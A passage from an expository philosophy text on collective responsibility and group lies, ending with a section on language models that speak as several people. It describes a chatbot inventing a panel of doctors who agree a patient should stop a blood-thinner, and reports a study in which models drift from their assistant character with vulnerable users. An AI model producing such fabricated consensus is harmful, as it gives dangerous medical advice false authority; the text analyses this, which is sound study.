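These individualists also raise a dilemma for anyone who blames the group. A committee can't feel guilty, so it will change only if particular people feel pressure to change it. If the blame passes to every member, it reaches people who don't deserve it, as it would if Rosa had written to the directors, demanded another meeting, and lost her promotion for being difficult. If the blame passes to nobody, it puts no pressure on anyone. Pettit's defenders can reply that the company could apologise and pay compensation from its own funds. But the individualists accept that too, since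 insurers regularly pay for harm that wasn't their fault.

The individualist reply is convincing when a better procedure was available, but less so otherwise. List and Pettit's theorem shows that every procedure has some drawback of this kind, and the company may have rightly picked the one that catches the most outbreaks. In that case I doubt that the patient's death calls for blame at all, because adopting the rule was a reasonable risk that turned out badly. Pettit has to rule this out before he can say that the death calls for more blame than the individual members bear.

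### When nobody's vote could have changed the result

Finding gaps systematically requires an exact definition of responsibility. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use a definition they call counterfactual responsibility. An agent is counterfactually responsible for an outcome if it happened and the agent had some course of action that would have prevented it whatever the others did. They base this on the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently, which Harry Frankfurt formulated in 1969 to argue against it. Even if the principle is true, it gives a necessary condition for responsibility that may not be sufficient.

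Now suppose that a warning really was due, and that the committee voted directly on whether to issue one. Priya, Tom and Rosa all voted against a warning. If any one of them had voted for one, the motion would still have lost by two to one, so none of them could have changed the result alone.

The definition asks for even more than the power to change the result. In (1, 0, 0), Tom could have changed it, given how the other two in fact voted. But he had no vote that guaranteed a warning whatever they did, and neither did Rosa. So nobody is counterfactually responsible in any of the four ways the motion can fail:

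(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1)

These four combinations of votes make up the responsibility gap. If we instead hold someone responsible whenever changing their vote would have changed the result, given how the others voted, the gap shrinks to (0, 0, 0). This is still odd, because no one would be responsible when all three voted to leave the public in danger, while someone would be responsible in the other three cases.

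The same difficulty arises wherever several causes would each have been enough. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, simulate a robot crossing the path of some pedestrians. The robot and one pedestrian both block the same two moves of a second pedestrian. If either had stayed put, the other would still have blocked those moves, so measuring each one's influence separately gives zero for both. If both had stayed put, the two moves would have been open. They therefore measure the influence of the pair. But this is a measure of causation, and blaming the pair for what it caused would require a further argument.

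### The price of having no gaps

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, examine gaps in responsibility, which they call voids, and fragmentation, where different people are responsible for different features of an outcome. They prove that, in a large class of situations, a procedure can rule out both only if it lets one person decide.

According to Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, the result assumes a setting like the discursive dilemma, in which everyone assesses the options at the same time using criteria fixed in advance. It also relies on a looser test of whether someone could have done otherwise. Since a single voter can almost never guarantee an outcome, Braham and van Hees ask whether she failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing it. This seems an improvement.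 When the committee unanimously votes against a warning that was due, each member failed to cast the vote that would have done most to get it issued, so all three are responsible.

The needless warning shows what fragmentation might look like. The committee found that the bacterium was in the water because of Priya and Tom's votes, that the amount was dangerous because of Priya and Rosa's, and that a warning would help because of Tom and Rosa's. No member voted for all three findings.

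If Priya decided everything herself, there would be neither a gap nor fragmentation, but she would make more mistakes than the committee. With the same 80% accuracy, she would issue a needed warning about 51% of the time, compared with 72% for the committee voting on the conditions. Having one person to blame probably doesn't justify the extra mistakes.

An individualist could welcome the theorem. She claimed only that particular people had to answer for particular things, not that one person had to answer for everything, and fragmentation seems to fit that claim. But she needs an argument that the fragments cover everything that calls for blame. Pettit would say that even with all three honest answers, nobody has answered for the patient's death.

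### Taking turns

Responsibility is sometimes easier to trace if people act in a known order. Suppose the three members vote aloud, first Priya, then Tom, then Rosa. If Priya votes to warn and Tom votes against, Rosa knows her vote will decide the outcome. If she votes against, she is counterfactually responsible. So is Tom, because he could have secured the warning by voting with Priya. The gap now contains only the two cases in which Priya and Tom both vote against, so Rosa's vote no longer matters.

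Jiang and Naumov call it diffusion when several people are responsible for the same thing, as Tom and Rosa are here. Fragmentation, by contrast, makes people responsible for different things. They count diffusion as a defect because people who share responsibility tend to blame one another. In one of their examples, a dance team must present a man and a woman in costumes of the same colour, and each dancer owns a red, a white and a blue costume. Ann, Bob and Charles forget to coordinate and turn up in three different colours. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. But if Bob and Charles dress first and Ann sees what they are wearing, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible if the team still fails.

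The order helps because it gives Ann complete control over the result when she makes her choice. Naumov and Tao call a procedure an elected dictatorship if, however things go, somebody has this kind of control at some point. They proved that, within the class of procedures they considered, elected dictatorships are exactly the ones without gaps when everybody can see what has happened so far. An elected dictatorship is milder than a permanent one, because who gets control can depend on what the others do.

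Having people decide in sequence doesn't always make someone responsible. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both the clemency board and the governor support clemency. The board decides first. If it refuses, the governor can't overrule it, so the governor isn't counterfactually responsible. But the board isn't either, because the governor might have refused anyway. If the prisoner was innocent, then on this definition nobody is responsible for his death.

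One might reply that the board should at least have passed the case to the governor, so that somebody would have had to answer for it. Jiang and Naumov formalize this idea by calling an agent second-order responsible if there is a gap and the agent could have acted in a way that guaranteed there was none. The board is therefore second-order responsible. So are Priya and Tom when they vote against the warning, since either of them could have left the decision to Rosa.

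The definition can be applied repeatedly. In Jiang and Naumov's main example, three factories decide in turn whether to release 20 kilograms of a pollutant into a river, and 15 kilograms will kill the fish. If only the third releases it, the third is counterfactually responsible. If the first holds back and the second releases it, nobody is counterfactually responsible, because the third might have killed the fish even if the second had not. But the second is second-order responsible. If the first factory releases its pollutant, there is a gap even at the second order, and the first factory is third-order responsible for it. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* agents each act once, no gap remains at order *n*, provided that some combination of choices would have avoided the harm.

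They also show that it is hard to check how many orders are needed. Deciding whether responsibility up to order *d* is enough is Π₂d₊₁-complete, which roughly means that it is as hard as evaluating statements that alternate 2*d* + 1 times between "for every choice" and "for some choice". With three voters the check is easy, because there are only eight cases. With sixty there are more than a billion billion, and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient shortcut works for every procedure.

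Somebody is therefore always responsible at some order, but it may not be the right party. The first factory released enough poison to kill every fish in the river, yet it is responsible only for the fact that nobody is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which seems perverse. The result is worse when the second and third factories both release their pollutant. The second is second-order responsible, but the third is responsible at no order, because the fish were already doomed. Jiang and Naumov prefer this to blaming the two factories as a group, which would let each blame the other. But the third factory knowingly poured 20 kilograms of poison into a river, and it is hard to believe that it bears no responsibility because another factory did so first.

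### An impossibility theorem for people and machines

Where these results look for the agents who are responsible, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint, look for a way to divide responsibility among people and AI agents that work together. They claim that once the AI agents are independent enough, no acceptable division exists. (Who should answer morally or legally for what an AI system does is a further question.) They state four axioms about each agent's share of responsibility for an outcome:

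1. Attributability: an agent has a share only if its own action affected how likely the outcome was.
2. Foreseeability Bound: an agent's share is no larger than the probability of the outcome given what the agent did and knew.
3. Non-Vacuity: at least one agent's share reaches some fixed minimum.
4. Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops of agents, with at least one person and one machine, in which each agent influences the next. For example, a diagnostic program informs a treatment program, which advises a doctor, whose notes go back into the diagnostic program. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure a machine's independence by multiplying two fractions: how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and how much of its beliefs is independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest such product among the machines in the loop, and *k* the number of agents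 in the smallest loop.

They argue that some outcome depends only on the agents in the loop, so by Attributability only those agents can have shares in it. They also argue that none of these agents can foresee the outcome with probability above 1 − *a*. By the Foreseeability Bound, the shares then add up to at most *k*(1 − *a*). If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*k*, this total is less than 1, so Completeness fails.

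In the trading firm example, the smallest loop has three agents, so the threshold is about 0.667. With *a* at 0.621, the agents' shares can add up to 3 × 0.379 = 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. With *a* at 0.7, they can add up to only 0.9, so a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to anyone. The theorem doesn't apply to arrangements without such loops, such as one where officials review what the machines draft and send nothing back.

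Rejecting Non-Vacuity wouldn't remove the contradiction, which doesn't depend on it. The Foreseeability Bound is a much better axiom to reject. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so the axiom limits his share of responsibility to a sixth. But Completeness requires the shares to add up to 1, and nobody else did anything. The axioms therefore conflict even in a case with one man, no machines and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that an acceptable division always exists below their threshold, but their proof needs the agents' probabilities to add up to at least 1. They take this requirement from a legal test for causation and don't derive it from the model.

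They defend the bound by citing the idea in tort law that liability should be proportional to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. But that probability differs from how likely the harm was beforehand. We may be certain that the man with the revolver caused the death even though his act was unlikely to kill. One can accept that people should be excused for wholly unforeseeable harm without thinking that a person who takes a one-in-six risk of killing someone is only a sixth responsible for the death.

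Completeness is doubtful too, because it treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided into shares. Two people who plan and carry out a murder together don't seem to be only half responsible each. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite joint and several liability in support of the axiom, but under that doctrine each defendant can be liable for all the damage. They do show that requiring the shares to add up to some smaller number only moves the threshold, but this doesn't address the objection that the shares aren't parts of a fixed total.

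They concede that the impossibility disappears if Attributability requires only that the group as a whole affected the outcome. The axiom is also stricter than it looks. If two factories each release enough poison to kill the fish, and each was certain to do so, neither changed the probability that the fish would die, so under the axiom neither can have a share of the responsibility.

The proof derives the limit of 1 − *a* from the agents' ignorance of what the machines will do, but the limit doesn't follow from that ignorance. An agent who has no idea what the machines will do can still be almost certain of the result if it is likely whatever they do. A bound in the appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the proof then drops that term without explanation. The paper's 3,000 simulated groups don't fix this because, as Tibebu and Shemtaga say, they test only whether the model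 is consistent with itself.

They suggest that coalitions of agents could take the responsibility that individuals can't. This would fill the gap in responsibility, much as Pettit's proposal does, but we would still need an independent reason to think we can properly blame a coalition of a doctor and two programs.

### Duties in a game

These results all concern responsibility for what has already happened. In *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, Tamminga and Hindriks (2019) model duties instead. They argue that group duties don't reduce to individual ones, even if we grant the individualist that a group is just a set of people and a group action is just a combination of what those people do.

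In their example, Angela and Bob can save a drowning man if they both swim out to him or if they both take a motorised dinghy. If one swims and the other takes the dinghy, he drowns. An outcome gets 1 if it is morally ideal and 0 if it isn't.

| | Bob swims | Bob takes the dinghy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Angela swims | 1 | 0 |
| Angela takes the dinghy | 0 | 1 |

One option dominates another if it does at least as well whatever everyone else does, and better in at least one case. An option is optimal if no other option dominates it. A person or group ought to bring something about if all of their optimal options ensure that it happens.

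For Angela, swimming is better if Bob swims, and taking the dinghy is better if he takes the dinghy. Neither option dominates the other, so both are optimal. Neither option ensures that the man lives, so it isn't true that Angela ought to save him, and the same goes for Bob. The pair has four options, and the two optimal ones both save the man. The pair therefore ought to save him, although it isn't true of either member that they ought to.

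A member can also have an obligation that the group lacks. Suppose all will be well if at least one of Angela and Bob phones for an ambulance. Angela's best option is to phone, whatever Bob does, so she ought to phone. But the pair has no obligation to see to it that Angela phones, since it would be just as good if only Bob did. The model does rule out direct contradictions, in which a group ought to bring something about and one of its members ought to prevent it. This holds only because Tamminga and Hindriks consider a single moral code at a single time. Copp's conflicts between a personal duty and a group's duty could still arise if the two duties came from different codes.

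Tamminga and Hindriks distinguish these individual obligations from member obligations, which arise when the group adopts a plan for doing what it ought to do. If Angela and Bob have agreed to swim and she takes the dinghy instead, she has done nothing wrong as an individual, because both of her options were optimal, but she has broken her member obligation. A good plan must work however the members carry it out. "Either we both swim or we both take the dinghy" is a bad plan, because one could swim while the other takes the dinghy, and the man would drown. If the group has a good plan and fails, at least one member has broken a member obligation, which is close to what Collins says about group agents. If the group had no plan, or a bad one, there may be no such member.

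They conclude that this supports collectivism, because a member obligation makes no sense without the group obligation that gives rise to it. An individualist can object that in their model any set of people counts as a group, so a group "ought" may mean only that certain combinations of actions would be best. She can also point out that Angela ought to swim if Bob swims, and to take the dinghy if he takes it. Bob has the same conditional duties, and whenever the man drowns, both have failed to do what they ought to have done given the other's choice.

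Conditional duties aren't always enough, though. Suppose four people are on the beach, and the man lives only if all four swim or all four take the dinghy. Two swim and two take the dinghy, so he dies. Nobody chose an option that was worse in every case, and nobody could have saved him by switching, given what the other three did. The group failed to do what it ought to have done, but no member broke an individual obligation in the model, even a conditional one.

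This case appears to fit the strong claim only if the people on the beach can't shout "Everyone swim!", as they normally could. If they can shout, each of them ought to. If they really have no way to communicate, it is doubtful that the group has a duty to save the man. Four people who each choose at random between two options will all choose the same one only one time in eight. Tamminga and Hindriks would say that the group ought to save him because some combination of actions would do it. Aas requires that a rescue be reasonably likely if everyone is ready to help, and one in eight is probably not likely enough.

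## When a claim belongs to a group and not to the speaker

A press officer who had never heard of the bacterium may have written the water committee's warning. If the warning turned out to be needless, nobody would expect her to answer for it, because the claim was the committee's. The resident of Mill Lane also wrote "we", as she did, but the accusation against the builder was his alone. Something other than the word "we" must therefore make a claim the group's.

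### Two ways for a group to speak

Most recent work on this question responds to the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who holds that a group can assert something in two ways. In a coordinated assertion, each member does something, and they all intend to convey the claim together by doing it. Marsili, in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, gives the examples of two scientists who write an article together and demonstrators who shout a slogan. Companies and governments usually speak through an authorised spokesperson instead. On Lackey's account, as Marsili reports it, this requires three things:

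1. The spokesperson reasonably intends to convey the claim through what she communicates.
2. She has the authority to speak for the group on matters of that kind.
3. She is exercising that authority when she speaks.

A press officer who speaks for a company on water quality can't commit it to a view on the next election. If a tobacco company's spokesman tells his wife on holiday that the company ignores the evidence about smoking, the company hasn't confessed to anything, because he is talking to her as her husband.

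Marsili points out that a speaker's authority can depend on more than the topic. A lawyer might be allowed to speak for a company only at weekends, or only if she doesn't contradict its earlier statements. He would ask only whether she had the authority to make this claim on this occasion.

A group can give someone this authority by vote, but Lackey thinks it can also come from a contract, from tradition, or from nobody objecting. Suppose protesters gather outside a dean's office, and on the first day one of them, Mary, tells reporters what "we" want. She is only giving her own opinion of what the others think. But if she keeps doing it and nobody objects, she eventually becomes their spokesperson. Lackey treats having this authority as a matter of fact, not of right, so Mary could have it even if the others keep quiet because she bullies them. Whether anyone may blame the others for what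 she says is a separate question.

Lackey also distinguishes bad spokespersons from rogue ones. A bad spokesperson has the authority but uses it carelessly or incompetently, so the group has made the claim and may have to retract it. A rogue lacks the authority or isn't exercising it, so the group can disown what she says. If two people say the same thing at a press conference, one by mistake and the other to expose the company, only the first commits the company to it.

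### Claims that no member makes

Suppose Philip Morris hires an outside spokesman and tells him that, no matter what, the company's position is that smoking is safe. A reporter asks about a disease that nobody at the company has heard of, and the spokesman answers that smoking doesn't cause it. According to Lackey, the company has asserted this, although none of its members asserts it or has any belief about it. In *Critical Notice*, a review of Lackey's 2021 book on groups, Ball accepts that a group can assert what no member does. He thinks the fact that some spokespersons aren't members is enough to show this.

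Lackey concludes that only the company made the assertion, not its spokesman. People who assert something should at least have reason to believe it, and we refer anyone who challenges it to them. Neither seems true of the spokesman. He is supposed to represent the company's view whatever he thinks himself, and if someone wants to see the evidence, the company has to produce it.

The spokesman can still be at fault even though the claim belongs to the company. If he knows that smoking kills people, he shouldn't tell them it is safe. Lackey can say that the spokesman is to blame for helping the company make a false claim, not for making one himself.

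Ludwig, who criticised Copp's examples of blameworthy groups with blameless members, also doesn't think spokespersons show that groups are agents. He compares a spokesperson to a banknote, which is money because people treat it as money. Her words count as the group's announcement because the people involved have given her that role. On this view, when a company "says" something, many people have helped make one person's words count as its statement. Some appointed her, and others took jobs under rules that allowed the appointment. Hormio (2022) notes in *Group Lies and the Narrative Constraint* that Ludwig's account needs no collective agent.

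Lackey objects that a spokesperson's role doesn't depend on everyone's cooperation. Suppose a police chief in a very sexist town appoints a woman as spokesperson and the townspeople refuse to listen to her. She still speaks for the department, and would even if one of its officers had joined only to undermine its rules. Ludwig thinks that people accept a group's arrangements by joining it, but this officer's acceptance seems empty.

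These are good objections to the idea that everybody has to go along, but an individualist needn't hold that idea. Individuals are still the ones acting when the chief appoints the spokesperson and other officials recognise his power to do so. We can therefore find out whether a spokesperson had authority without first deciding whether the group is an agent. The disagreement returns when we ask who is answerable for the claim. Lackey says the group is. If Ludwig is right that there is no agent beyond the individuals, it must be some or all of the people who stand behind the spokesperson.

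### When a group lies

Lackey, as quoted by Hormio, says that a group lies if it states something to someone, believes the statement is false, and intends to be deceptive about whether it is true. Being deceptive includes concealing information as well as trying to produce a false belief.

The definition depends on what groups believe, which Lackey determines by looking at their members. Dunn's review, which shares the title *The Epistemology of Groups* with Lackey's book, gives her two conditions for group belief. A significant percentage of the operative members must believe the claim, and their grounds for believing it must not be substantively incoherent when combined. Operative members are those with the authority to decide on the matter. In a school, for instance, the teachers are operative members for decisions about teaching but not about meals.

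She counts beliefs this way because a group could otherwise choose what it believes. Suppose every director of a tobacco company knows that smoking causes cancer, but the board formally votes to accept that it doesn't. If the vote settled what the company believed, the company could deny the link in its advertisements without lying, which a vote shouldn't make possible.

Lackey says assertion differs from belief because we can authorise other people to assert things for us. A client can have her lawyer speak for her in court, but she can't have the lawyer believe something for her. So a group can assert something that none of its members asserts, but it can believe something only if at least one member does.

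Dunn replies that a group may be unable to choose its beliefs even when they come from a voting rule. If its charter fixes the rule and members vote for what they think is true, nobody can arrange the result to suit an advertisement. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, also denies that Lackey's argument from lying is decisive.

On the water committee, Priya, Tom and Rosa all think that no warning is due, and their different reasons don't obviously conflict. So on Lackey's account the committee probably believes this too. If it follows its rule and announces that a warning is due, it asserts something it believes to be false. It still isn't lying on her definition, because it doesn't intend to be deceptive. But it seems strange that a committee can't believe the conclusion of a procedure it adopted to reach conclusions.

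### Hyska's scheming executive

Requiring an intent to deceive means that the committee counts as honest, but it may also protect people who should be blamed. In *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*, Hyska (2023) imagines a drug company's spokesperson who is asked whether its slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill. She is authorised to answer but doesn't know what the company thinks, so she makes her best guess and says it is safe. Most of the board believe it is unsafe, because confidential tests have shown that crushing the pill increases the risk of overdose and addiction.

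On Lackey's account, the company has asserted something that it believes to be false. But the board members didn't intend the spokesperson's statement to deceive anyone, since they didn't know she was making it. If everyone acted in good faith, perhaps we can accept that the company didn't lie. Hyska then adds to the example an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive the public. In this version, the company seems to escape blame it deserves.

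Lackey mostly leaves open what a group's intention is. She could adopt a theory on which a company can intend something that hardly anyone in it intends, as long as some state of the company produces actions in the way intentions do. But she said that a group's states can differ from its members' states only where we can authorise others to act for us, and we can't authorise someone to intend for us any more than to believe for us. Hyska argues that, by Lackey's own principle, group intentions should therefore depend on what members intend, and the company does not count as lying. If Lackey drops the principle, she needs another reason for treating assertion differently from belief.

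Lackey might reply that the executive is the operative member. If it is his job to decide what spokespersons know, his intention to deceive is arguably the company's, whatever the board had in mind. This reply works only if he has that job. If he interfered with the briefing without authority, it is more natural to say that he used the company to deceive the public.

Hyska points out that each director on the board might have seen the tests while thinking that the others hadn't. On Lackey's account, the company would then believe that the crushed pill was unsafe, but might also believe that it believed the pill was safe.

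### Marsili: what a group commits itself to

Marsili objects to Lackey's conditions for a different reason. Suppose a company discovers that the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. It tells its marketing department to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true, and hopes customers will conclude that the product is safe. Lackey requires only that the spokesperson intend to convey the claim, so on her account the company has lied by asserting that the e-cigarette is safe. Marsili thinks the company has misled its customers without lying to them.

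On his alternative, a group asserts a claim through a spokesperson only if she explicitly states it, presents it as true, and has the authority to commit the group to it. Commitment means that the group must give reasons if someone challenges the claim, and that it is open to social sanctions, such as criticism or a damaged reputation, if the claim proves false.

Marsili also drops the requirement that a liar intend to deceive, and he doesn't require the liar to fully believe that the statement is false. Suppose a government's security council thinks another country probably doesn't have weapons of mass destruction, but announces that it does. Marsili counts this as a lie because the council is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. If an oil company calls its chemicals safe without having any idea whether they are, it is bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's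 sense of not caring about the truth, rather than lying.

It isn't obvious how to measure a group's confidence when its members disagree. In one of Marsili's examples, 10% of the members think a claim is certainly true, 20% think it is likely true, 30% are uncertain, 25% think it is likely false, and 15% think it is certainly false. If "likely true" means a probability of 75% and "likely false" means 25%, the average is about 46%, and the group would barely count as lying. But if the members who think it likely true are 90% sure, and those who think it likely false give it a 40% chance, the average is 53% and the group would be sincere. Marsili leaves open how to combine the members' attitudes, and averaging is only one possibility.

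If lying doesn't require an intent to deceive, the scheming executive's company lied about the pill. Unfortunately, so did the company whose spokesperson made an honest guess. The water committee would also be lying if we used Lackey's account of group belief. Marsili can avoid that result because he takes no position on what group belief is. He also allows that his definition may need refining for speakers who misspeak. But a refinement that excused a company whenever its board didn't know what its spokesperson was saying would excuse the scheming executive's company too.

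### Volkswagen's denial

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen fitted cars with software to cheat emissions tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more pollutants than US rules allowed. When evidence of the fraud emerged, the company denied cheating.

On both accounts, an authorised denial is Volkswagen's own assertion, and whether it was a lie depends partly on what the company believed. Hyska recounts that Volkswagen at one point blamed "a couple of software engineers". If those engineers were the only people who knew, then on Lackey's account we have to ask whether they were operative members. They weren't in charge of the company, but deciding what the software did may have been their job. Marsili's account doesn't settle this either, because he doesn't say whose beliefs make up the company's.

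Lackey's and Marsili's accounts differ if we change the statement. Suppose Volkswagen had advertised only that its diesel cars passed the official tests, which was true only because it cheated. On Lackey's conditions, Volkswagen would have asserted that the cars were clean, and so lied, while on Marsili's it would have misled people without lying. Marsili's verdict fits the usual meaning of "lie" better, but Volkswagen would still have no moral excuse, since it would have designed the advertisement to produce the same false belief.

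Marsili invents another version, in which the directors' guilt has been proved beyond doubt, but a legal loophole protects them as long as the company denies that they knew. So the company issues a denial that it doesn't expect anyone to believe. Marsili counts this as a lie, and most people would probably agree. His account handles this version better than Lackey's, because Lackey would have to find some information that the company still intended to conceal, which is difficult when everyone already has the evidence.

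### Claims that travel through other bodies

To decide whose knowledge counts, Hormio proposes two conditions for an honest statement by a highly organised group with expertise. First, the statement must not conflict with what the group has said before, what it knows, or what its relevant subgroups believe, unless there is a coherent reason for the change. Second, the group must have formed its position in good faith from the best available evidence.

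Hormio's main example is an invented fossil-fuel company whose own scientists have confirmed the danger of climate change in a report to the board. For ideological reasons, the directors sincerely don't believe the report, and the company advertises that climate science is poorly understood. Hormio says the company is lying, because the scientists are its operative members on whether the science is reliable and their report reached the people who needed it. Volkswagen's engineers might similarly count as its experts on the software, but whether the company knew about the cheating would depend on whether they had told anyone who should have known.

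The argument shows that the advertisement doesn't honestly state what the company knows. It is less clear that the advertisement is a lie, because the directors might be deceiving themselves or might not care whether it is true. But they had the report and chose to ignore it, so the company has little excuse either way.

Hormio says the company also can't excuse itself by hiring a consultancy to provide ideologically convenient answers or by funding only the few climate scientists who disagree with the rest, because such sources wouldn't give it good-faith grounds for its own advertisement. But the company doesn't necessarily assert what these other bodies publish. If a consultancy publishes a report in its own name and has no authority to commit the company, the report's claims aren't the company's assertions on either Lackey's or Marsili's account. The company can still be responsible for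 paying somebody to mislead the public.

Much of the fossil fuel industry's messaging goes through other organizations. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying on climate, found that industry associations used narratives undermining climate policy more intensively than individual companies did. Northeastern University's *The 8 talking points fossil fuel companies use to obstruct climate action* describes an analysis of more than 22,000 tweets from think tanks and industry groups funded by ExxonMobil. These groups often spread the idea that climate change isn't threatening.

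An industry association with members and a board can make claims of its own. These are also its members' claims if the members have authorised it to speak for them, but paying a subscription doesn't by itself show that they have. Other groups may only appear to make their own claims. For example, a coal-industry trade association created and funded two bodies that looked like citizens' campaigns, Informed Citizens for the Environment and the Greening Earth Society. If only the sponsor decides what such a body publishes, the claims are the sponsor's, and the citizens serve only to make them more believable.

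### Four checks

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any harmful claim someone makes as "we". The list is this reference's own synthesis.

1. Is there a group, with actual members and not just a name?
2. Does it have a way of deciding what to say?
3. Did it authorise the speaker to make this claim?
4. Who is committed to the claim, and so has to defend it or answer for it if it is false?

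The second and third questions are easy to answer when people speak together, because demonstrators who chant a slogan only have to join in and don't need a spokesperson. When one language model writes as a panel of experts, the first question is whether there is a panel. The fourth question matters most in practice, but the other three usually have to be answered first.

On Mill Lane the answers depend on how we fill in the story:

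| What happened | Check that fails | Whose claim it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One resident invented the association | Is there a group? | The resident's |
| Forty households joined, but they have no way of deciding anything | Does it have a way of deciding? | That of the people who wrote or agreed to the letter |
| The association has a committee, but its treasurer wrote the letter without permission | Did it authorise the speaker? | The treasurer's |
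| The committee told its secretary to write the letter | None | The association's |

In the original story, the resident owes an apology to his neighbours as well as to the builder, because he falsely claimed that the neighbours supported the accusation. The neighbours owe the builder nothing for the letter, though any of them who repeated the accusation knowing it was false would have made it themselves.

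If forty households have joined but can't make decisions as a group, people other than the letter's writer may still be responsible for its accusation. Those who read and signed the letter have made the accusation together, unlike those who only gave their names to a mailing list.

The treasurer who wrote without permission is a rogue, and the association can disown his letter. It should do so publicly once it finds out, because the builder is losing customers while people think the accusation is the association's. If the association doesn't object and he keeps sending letters, Lackey would say that he eventually gets the authority he claimed. That requires members who know about the letters and could object. The resident who invented the association can't acquire authority this way, however long his neighbours stay silent, because there is no association to give it to him.

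When the committee did authorise the letter, the association must withdraw it and compensate the builder, but this doesn't clear the people involved. Ball contrasts Volkswagen, which blamed individuals instead of the company, with National Semiconductor, which had failed to test chips it sold to the US Defense Department. National Semiconductor accepted responsibility but wouldn't blame any particular employee. Both companies treated responsibility as belonging to either the company or its people, but not both. A secretary who knew that the builder was innocent is to blame for writing the letter, even though the claim is the association's.

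Finally, suppose the letter had only advised residents to count their copper pipes after the builder visited. On Marsili's account, the association would have implied that he steals without asserting it, so it would not be committed to defending that claim. But the builder would lose the same customers, and the people who approved the letter would still owe him a correction.

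## Experiments on language models that speak as several people

Nadia's father takes a drug to prevent blood clots, and lately he bruises easily. She asks a chatbot to play a panel of five doctors who discuss whether he should stop taking it and come to an agreement. The chatbot writes a discussion in which Dr Adeyemi, a cardiologist, thinks the bruises are a warning sign, and Dr Brandt, a pharmacologist, agrees. Dr Castillo hesitates, Dr Dunne reassures him, and Dr Ek concludes, "We all agree that he should stop." This advice is dangerous because suddenly stopping such a drug can lead to a stroke.

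### How one text generator produces a consensus

A language model takes a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, a token being a word or part of a word. A program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Nadia's panel came about roughly like this:

1. The text starts with her request. The model learned from a vast amount of human writing, including plays and interviews, so a likely continuation is a name, a colon and a speech.
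2. Once the word "cardiologist" is in the text, things a cardiologist might say become more probable. The same network computes the next token whichever doctor is speaking.
3. When Dr Brandt's turn comes, the text already contains everything Dr Adeyemi said. Second speakers at polite meetings often build on the first, so a speech that does the same is likely.
4. Nadia asked for an agreement, so an ending in which everyone agrees is much more probable than one in which Dr Castillo walks out.

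Suppose five real doctors, working independently, are each right about such questions 80% of the time, and we have no idea of the answer beforehand. The odds that one doctor's opinion is correct are 4 to 1. If all five give the same opinion, the odds are 4⁵, or 1,024, to 1. But if what Dr Adeyemi says is right 80% of the time and the others always agree with it, the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many doctors Nadia asks for.

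Her panel is probably somewhat better than that. Dr Dunne's speech might include the risk of a stroke, which the first three had left out, and the discussion might then reach the opposite conclusion. The longer discussion would then have helped, but we can't measure how much by counting the names.

The panel fails the first of the four checks on whether a claim belongs to a group, because it has no members. It also has no procedure for deciding. The discussion looks like one, but Dr Castillo could not have blocked the decision, and nobody authorised Dr Ek to announce it. If the father's own doctor challenges the advice, no one on the panel can defend it. So the panel is an apparent group, like the Mill Lane association. But a resident wrote the Mill Lane letter and clearly meant people to believe it, whereas it is less clear who, if anyone, has told Nadia that her father should stop taking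 his drug.

### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. Part of the idea comes from a 2022 text by the writer Janus, which describes a language model as a simulator and its characters as simulacra. The simulator is the model together with the program that samples from it. It can produce any number of characters, which exist only while it runs.

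On this account, a language model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the text grows, whereas an actor usually knows his part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot need not settle on one, because it can make each answer fit the earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well.

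Nadia can try the same thing with her panel. If all five doctors recommend on the second attempt that her father keep taking the drug, the opinions in the first transcript can't have been ones the doctors already held. If the second attempt matches the first, that shows only that the model is very likely to give this answer, which could still be wrong.

According to Shanahan and colleagues, the simulator has no beliefs or goals, and the characters have no true voice behind them because it is "role-play all the way down". They conclude that a chatbot can neither deceive anyone deliberately nor assert a falsehood in good faith, although its characters can resemble people who do. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may name France as the champions, as a person who hadn't heard the news would. Dr Brandt may similarly sound like an honest pharmacologist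 with an out-of-date textbook.

They were mainly describing models that had only learned to continue text. Companies then train their models to play one particular character, a helpful assistant. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for this character inside three models. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, from editors and jesters to ghosts and hives, and asked it the same 240 questions in every role. For each role they averaged the activations, the numbers the network computes as it writes, and looked for the largest differences between the averages.

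In all three models, the biggest difference was between fantastical characters, such as bards, and roles like reviewer or consultant. The default assistant was almost at the consultants' end of this range. Running the same texts through a version of one model from before its assistant training gave nearly the same pattern, so the assistant seems to be built out of characters the model had already learned from human writing. Lu and colleagues also found that the models drifted away from the assistant character in some conversations, particularly with emotionally vulnerable users, and conclude that the training ties a model to that character only loosely.

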